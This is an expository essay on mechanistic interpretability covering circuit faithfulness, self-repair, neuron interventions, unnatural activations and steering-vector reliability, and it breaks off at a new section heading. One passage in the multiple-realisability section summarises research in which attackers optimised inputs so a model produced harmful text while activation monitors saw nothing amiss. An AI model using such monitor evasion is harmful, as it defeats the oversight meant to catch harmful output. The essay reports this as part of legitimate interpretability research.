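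"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Together, these heads detect the names in the text so far, exclude any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
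| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles includes what the heads write and where they attend, as well as the size of their effects. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John".

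They then tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average over the prompts with unrelated names, the margin changed by 0.46, or 13%. They describe the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance, which is its faithfulness. They left the MLPs intact in these tests. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible. The circuit therefore explains how heads route the names, but not the whole computation.

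A faithful circuit can still be missing something, such as the second copy of a mechanism that the model has in duplicate. If a researcher removes the first copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with the other copy. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit to be complete, meaning that for every set K of its heads this gap should be small:

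incompleteness = |margin of the circuit without K − margin of the model without K|

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so they could test only a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built sets one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit therefore predicts the effect of removing many sets of heads but is badly wrong about some.

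They also checked that the circuit was minimal. For every head in the circuit, they found a set of other heads such that, after those were removed, removing this head too changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, so the test shows only that every head has some effect.

Judging circuits by faithfulness alone can lead a researcher to choose the worse explanation. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers had a margin within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete.

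If GPT-2 small finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors didn't come simply from adding a sentence. This is a successful prediction about new inputs, although, as they point out, someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the original prompts doesn't cover.

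### Self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the search and found the eight backup heads, which now had the largest direct effects on the answer. Before the removal, four had behaved much like name movers. The others had either copied both names equally or favoured "John".

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example that shows how to measure this. A head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token. A researcher removes the head, and the score falls by only 0.2. Later components must have made up the rest:

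self-repair = head's direct contribution − fall in the score = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

Someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers, this did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution would by itself, although one would expect at least as much, since later layers may depend on it too.

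They traced the difference to two kinds of response. In their main examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. It also made some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, lower it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged for different reasons. A later MLP may always cancel the component's contribution, so that it never reaches the output. Alternatively, another head may compensate only when the component is missing, even though the component normally supplies the answer. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't show whether the component causes the answer in the normal run.

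Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and they say this disproves the guess. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout might still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was irregular. When a given head was removed, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the contribution had no clear relationship to how much the score fell without the head.

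Part of the effect turned out to be simple arithmetic. Before the final scoring step, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, an operation called layer normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more:

new score = (old size / new size) × (old score − head's contribution)

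If the old score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio of the sizes is 1.02, the new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has compensated for the head's removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation can make the problem worse. For one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, zeroing the output could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been increasing that score.

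Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases where that head contributed most. But the neurons involved varied across tokens. For a head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

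Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, even when nothing has been removed from the model. The backup heads also began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A plausible explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, but the name movers usually act first and remove the signal. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to all heads, since Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

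### Can redundancy be mapped?

Some researchers think that self-repair reveals a limit to causal explanation itself. In their view, a causal explanation of a behaviour names the parts responsible and predicts that changing them will change the behaviour. If the network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal routes, that prediction fails, and knowing one route does little to help predict or control what the network does.

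Philosophers call this property multiple realisability. Their usual example is pain, which animals with very different nervous systems may share, in which case pain is not a single kind of brain state. In neural networks, supporters of the argument also cite 2024 work by Bailey and others on monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. Attackers optimised inputs that made the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of it, and the attackers still succeeded after the defenders had retrained the monitor more than 70 times.

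One could reply that redundancy is another causal fact that researchers can map. Wang and colleagues mapped it by removing the name movers and searching again. The result is a more complicated regularity, in which the name movers supply the name and, if they are missing, these eight heads do. McGrath and colleagues found that the size of the compensation can also be quite predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the ablated attention layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation.

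*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some more support. The researchers compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they scaled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B up or down before the next layer read it, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead, although they warn that this may be a separate kind of self-repair.

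So something resembling compensation happens all the time in these models, and researchers can measure it. A component's direct contribution is therefore an imperfect measure of its importance, because the next layer may cancel part of it on every run.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Having many neurons involved is less of an obstacle to finding causal laws if a person can interpret each one.

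The reply has limits. The indirect object circuit already included eight backup heads when the search for bad combinations found a gap of 87%. If different neurons do the repairing on different prompts, a full map may be too long to offer much compression. A map of how a model responds to ablations is also of little help in predicting how it will respond to an attacker searching for a route the map omits.

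The argument from multiple realisability is more convincing about control than about explanation. When the model runs normally, the name mover heads produce the name, even if other heads would have done so in their absence. But it doesn't follow that removing the name movers will stop the model from producing the name. Anyone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by removing the heads that produce it has to test directly whether the behaviour stops.

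### From "Scar" to "Simba"

Redundancy also affects how to interpret demonstrations in which researchers change a model's answer by intervening on a small group of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 91%.

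Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment but argues that it leaves open whether four of the neurons would have been enough, whether a completely different group would have done the same, and whether the group would have any effect on a differently worded riddle. Yavuz couldn't run a model of that size, so the experiments use new groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

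Yavuz first tested the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to hurt the answer most. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and the subsets that mattered most for one wording also mattered most for others. Zeroing a group chosen on the original questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. These results look like a successful discovery by the usual standards.

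But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed, because the activations were nearly the same across questions. A typical activation had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by only about 0.12. The neurons therefore supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, much like the constant component that ranks highly under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The regularity holds for new questions, but there was no evidence that the neurons carry any information about Paris or Stockholm.

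Yavuz then turned to questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer this one, a model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer the bridge. Three models correctly answered nearly all the single steps in 20 such chains, but only 11 or 12 of the full two-step questions. For each model, Yavuz studied the 10 or 11 chains it answered correctly by a reasonable margin.

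For each chain, Yavuz ran the simpler question (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 chosen neurons into the run on the full question. If the effect exceeds the margin, the model's answer flips to the bridge.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains in which the full group flips the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
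| Smallest subset that flips it: range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the group's own chain, as a multiple of the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. When Yavuz let the patched models write out their answers, the answers began with the bridge in 26 of the 32 cases. The full group was rarely needed to flip an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that did so had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

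Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons may be interchangeable contributions to one sum rather than two separate mechanisms. Suppose intervening on each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, intervening on any five flips the answer, and many pairs of such sets don't overlap. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine, and any two sets of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the initial margin differs.

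Yavuz's data fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although a group's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Among flipped chains with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little. Still, the difference suggests that whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

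The content of the patched activations mattered, but less than the flips suggest, because part of the effect came from disrupting the original activations, regardless of what replaced them. Patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's score by 3.7, so it did more than damage the right answer. However, copying the neurons' values from the full question of an unrelated chain also removed most of the margin, with median reductions between 85% and 92%.

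This is relevant to the Goodfire demonstration because the models' usual mistake on two-step questions was to give the bridge as the answer. "Simba" is therefore a likely answer from a model with some damage to its second step. In Yavuz's Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing a group of 12 neurons also changed "Scar" to "Simba". Comparing with random neurons rules out the possibility that any damage would have this effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen neurons represent *The Lion King*.

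The groups' effects were invariant only over a narrow range. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the same subsets remained the most effective, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other chains, the same neurons had little effect, even when given activations from the appropriate first-step question. These findings support a separate small law for each question, and the more general observation that a search usually finds such a group.

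The samples were small, with at most 11 chains per model and only one random group for each question. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt and found subsets only within groups chosen mainly for their neurons' individual effects. Other groups, including ones whose neurons matter only in combination, could exist elsewhere in the models. These experiments don't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, but they do show that such a demonstration would be more informative if it also measured the effect of values from other questions, the sizes of sufficient subsets, and the original margin.

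### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens, even when every copied activation value comes from a real run.

Suppose that a layer has two activations and that, over all inputs of some class, their values fill a disc of radius r around a centre. One input gives the point (r, 0), measured from the centre, and another gives (0, r). Both are on the edge of the disc. If a researcher copies the first activation from one run into the other, the result is:

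patched point = (r, r)

distance from the centre = √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

The patched point is outside the disc, so no natural input of that class produces it. Grant and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes. Any convex shape other than such a box excludes some combinations of individually allowed values, and a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually create one of them.

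They then measured the problem for three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The first method adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured how far the altered activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. This distance was always greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

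An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer's weights map a direction to zero, a change along it can't affect anything later. If the rest of the network uses only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference to the behaviour, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations. Whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to support.

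The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under the intervention. They built a small network to show this. It has four activations, x1 to x4, which feed three units. With pos(z) again meaning z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the units compute:

u1 = pos(0.75 × x1 + 0.25 × x2 + 0.5 × x4 − 0.5)

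u2 = pos(x2 − 0.5)

u3 = pos(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

The network classifies an input as A if the sum of the units is above zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. To change the classification from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
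| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in one case the answer changes to A only because of u3, which is inactive on every natural input. The network never produces A this way on its own, so the intervention's success does not show that the difference captures how the network recognises A.

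Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest point between natural A activations and checking whether the effect remains. In this example it disappears, which they take to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the check is too strict here, because it moves both altered inputs to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A inputs, and the network classifies that point as B. The other intervention therefore also fails the check, even though it worked through u1 just as a natural A input does. Looking at which units became active shows more clearly whether an effect came from an unnatural state.

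An intervention can also cause changes that affect behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an input representing the context. With the altered activation in place, the network still output A when the context value was below 0.75, but switched to C above that. Without the intervention, no value below 1 would have produced C. A researcher who tested only low values would have missed the switch, which is a good reason to test an intervention in varied contexts before stating a law about it, even if nobody can test them all.

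To reduce such problems, they propose adding a term to the training of alignment maps. After an intervention, the algorithm says which value each variable should now have. The researcher averages the activations from natural inputs that have those values, and penalises the map for producing something far from this average:

total loss = weight × distance from the natural average + error in the network's answers

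In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Grant and colleagues found that a small weight on the distance term brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training maps with only the distance term reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. This suggests that natural interventions help regularities extend to new cases, although the evidence comes only from the artificial task. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that interventions that stay close to natural activations may still activate hidden pathways.

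### Directions that only seem to matter

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described the problem behind the diagonal direction that made a subject's gender seem to control whether a verb was plural. Such a misleading direction lies halfway between two others. The first, which they call disconnected, differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later computation. The second, which they call dormant, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

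Makelov and colleagues explain why this should be common in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the MLP's output. If two components pass information to each other through the residual stream, an MLP between them is likely to pick up that information in some of these dimensions. A search that optimizes only for changes in the model's output can then combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction.

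They found an example in the indirect object task. Distributed alignment search produced a single direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the earlier circuit analysis had given that MLP a negligible role. They also found a direction for the same information that seemed genuine, and checked it with further experiments on how the model used it. They conclude that patching along a direction can work, but a change in the output isn't enough to show it has. They consider the residual stream a safer place to look than the inside of an MLP.

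The same idea may explain why edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds no sign of a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights never stored the fact.

Another description of the misleading direction is that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out. The patch would then reveal something real by disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to their own but find it implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. In a 2024 reply, Wu and others objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations most people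 would accept. They also argued that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

A simple experiment can help show whether the effect of patching along a direction in an MLP is an illusion of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe. The researcher removes the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, then patches again along what is left. If the effect was an illusion, it should vanish, because the remaining dormant part would have the same value on both prompts and patching it would change nothing. If the effect survives, the difference between the prompts was at least reaching the rest of the network before the intervention.

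## Replication across prompts, settings, training runs and models

Even after a researcher has ruled out unnatural activations and misleading directions, a result can still depend on one set of prompts, one scoring method or one trained network. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is a useful first example because other researchers have rescored it in many ways since Wang and colleagues reported that it recovers 87% of the model's margin.

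### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what to replace the activations with
- at which token positions to do this
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
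- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads outside the circuit at specific positions, replacing their activations with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the scores rose substantially. Scores fell when they ablated at every position and, for whole heads, when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, but the median score across prompts was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's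 did.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1:

average the margins first: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

average the percentages: (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. Averaging the percentages gives this circuit a substantially higher score.

Scores also varied from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues worried that the circuit matches the model only on average, because very high and very low scores cancel out.

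Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a full-model effect close to zero. If swapping the key word changes the full model's output by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, the circuit scores 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.02. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, the full model's effect was usually tiny on the prompts with the worst scores. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Division by near-zero effects explains the outliers better than it explains the spread among ordinary prompts, and it does not explain the differences between ablation methods.

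Those differences can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it when the activation is replaced with one from another input, which preserves that information. Three automatic methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network and another compiled one because they searched by swapping in other inputs, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key.

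A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those that the search rejected, while a stricter test keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on circuits for copying repeated text. In Pythia 1.4B, a small set of connections scored about 85 percentage points higher under the looser test than under the strict one. In Pythia 70M, the gap was 22 points. The looser score alone may therefore make a circuit look nearly complete when the selected connections can hardly do the task.

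"This circuit recovers 87% of the margin" can still be a causal law in Woodward's sense if the statement specifies the ablation, but it holds over a much smaller range of conditions than its wording suggests.

### New samples of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would change with another sample. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

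One study first used exact patching in GPT-2 small to measure the effect of every connection on every prompt. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

Méloux and colleagues take this as evidence that a connection's effect is volatile and not a fixed property. That is fair for single prompts, but averages vary much less. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Exact patching could therefore support a fairly precise law about average effects, at least for prompts like those in the sample.

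The search for a circuit then turns the averages into a list by keeping the connections with the highest scores. A connection near the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change in its score. To compare two lists, the researchers calculated:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search after changing the data in three ways. One was bootstrapping, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is the same size.

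| Change to the data | Average overlap | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Reshuffling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections are sensitive to sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But new prompts also bring sampling noise, so another factor, such as dataset size, may be involved. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and circuits for that task often performed badly.

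The search settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven reasonable versions of the method gave circuits whose overlap with the most typical one was as low as 0.09 for the year task and 0.07 for the indirect object task. But the indirect object circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

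Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, and better arithmetic can reduce it. The usual method moves the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, measures the slope at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each slope by the change that happens at that step:

usual score = total change in activation × average slope

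revised score = sum over steps of (change at this step × slope at this step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the slope is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation contributes 4. The usual score multiplies the total change by the average slope, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. The revised score multiplies the change in each step by that step's slope and adds the results, which gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4.

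Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The revised method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the original method's, and often more, and were about as faithful. They kept each sentence template separate in this test because mixing templates was a bigger problem than sampling.

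### Different circuits for different sentences

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts to see how much the template matters. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits depended on the template in a similar way in Pythia 160M and on the other two tasks.

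One paper concludes that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, since there are endless ways to phrase a task. It also reports patching a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and finding that it encouraged singular verbs on another.

This is in some tension with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, which could hide large differences between templates.

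OpenAI researchers have trained language models in which most weights are zero, partly to get smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the extra overlap may only show that these models reuse the same few parts for everything, not that they use one circuit for every phrasing of a task.

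Two circuits can have few connections in common because the model has several routes that do the same job and the search happened to keep different ones. Low overlap alone therefore does not show that the model works in two different ways. To find out whether it does, researchers have to take a circuit found under one condition and test it under another.

### Circuits that can stand in for one another

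*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a simple copying task. The model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The words are random, so only the repetition indicates the answer. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With five Pythia models and three independent samples per condition, this gave 75 circuits.

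The circuits looked only slightly specialised. Two circuits for the same band overlapped a little more than two circuits for different bands, and in most models neither overlap was high. The researchers then took the connections that every condition shared, added those unique to one band, and measured how much this improved accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
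|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. They were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three samples.

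In Pythia 1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those shared by at least three recovered nearly all of it. This result fits a model with several interchangeable routes, where each search keeps a different selection of them. If every circuit were a single chain plus noise, the connections shared by all five conditions would have been enough. Yavuz similarly found separate groups of neurons that could each flip the same answer.

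This test is informative only if it can detect different mechanisms when they exist, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two. One cue at the start of the prompt signalled that the model should copy from the text, and another that it should ignore the text and use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that using the table relied on MLPs. Circuits for the two cues had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches with the same cue, and connections specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

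The evidence from copying activations between prompts is also weaker than it looks. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and in the four larger models the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. But they report this for the layer where copying worked best, which was among the last four layers in each of those models. By then the vector may largely contain the answer itself. If so, the result shows little about how the model found the answer.

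The circuits were also not quite interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The common-word circuits were smaller, so they probably lacked something that rare words need. This pattern didn't recur on subject-verb agreement, where connections specific to one band of nouns again helped the other bands almost as much as their own.

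These results count against laws about particular connections but support laws about a circuit's function. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three searches within a single band, so a law that copying requires a particular connection would often fail on the next sample. But a circuit found on one sample of words also copied other samples from the same band, with 99% to 102% of its original accuracy.

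Nobody has yet run the same test on the two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found. Unlike a change in word frequency, a new template can change where the subject is and what stands between it and the verb. The patch with the reversed effect suggests that the model might then need a different method. Until someone systematically swaps the circuits for the two groups, it is unclear whether they are two mechanisms or two samples of the same mechanism.

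### Steering vectors that reverse

Steering is a more practical test of whether an intervention carries over to new inputs. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more honest. One common recipe uses questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour:

steering vector = average of (activation with the answer that shows it − activation with the other answer)

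In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its normal size, and measured the margin between the two answers. They define steerability as the slope of this margin against the strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

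Every dataset had some inputs with a negative slope, and on several datasets they made up almost half. The average slope can easily hide this. If the slope is 2 on 60% of inputs and −1 on 40%, the average is 0.8, and a paper that reports only the average will describe the vector as working.

Part of the variation came from the format of the question. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, so the steering vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet it worked much better for A on some datasets and for B on others. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" often worked better. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

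Steering vectors that worked well under the original prompt also tended to work when the surrounding instructions changed, for example to tell the model to show the behaviour or to avoid it. On average, though, they worked less well, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it wouldn't otherwise do.

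Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, although the models differ in size, design and training data. How steerable a behaviour is therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to elicit it, than on the model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the training activations that predict where steering works. The first is how closely the activation differences for individual question pairs align with their average, since one vector can represent them all only if they point in roughly the same direction. The second is how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate. Researchers can check both properties before steering, so a law about steering could include them as conditions. However, they are statistical predictors of reliability and don't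 guarantee that a vector will work on a particular input.

### Heads that change jobs during training

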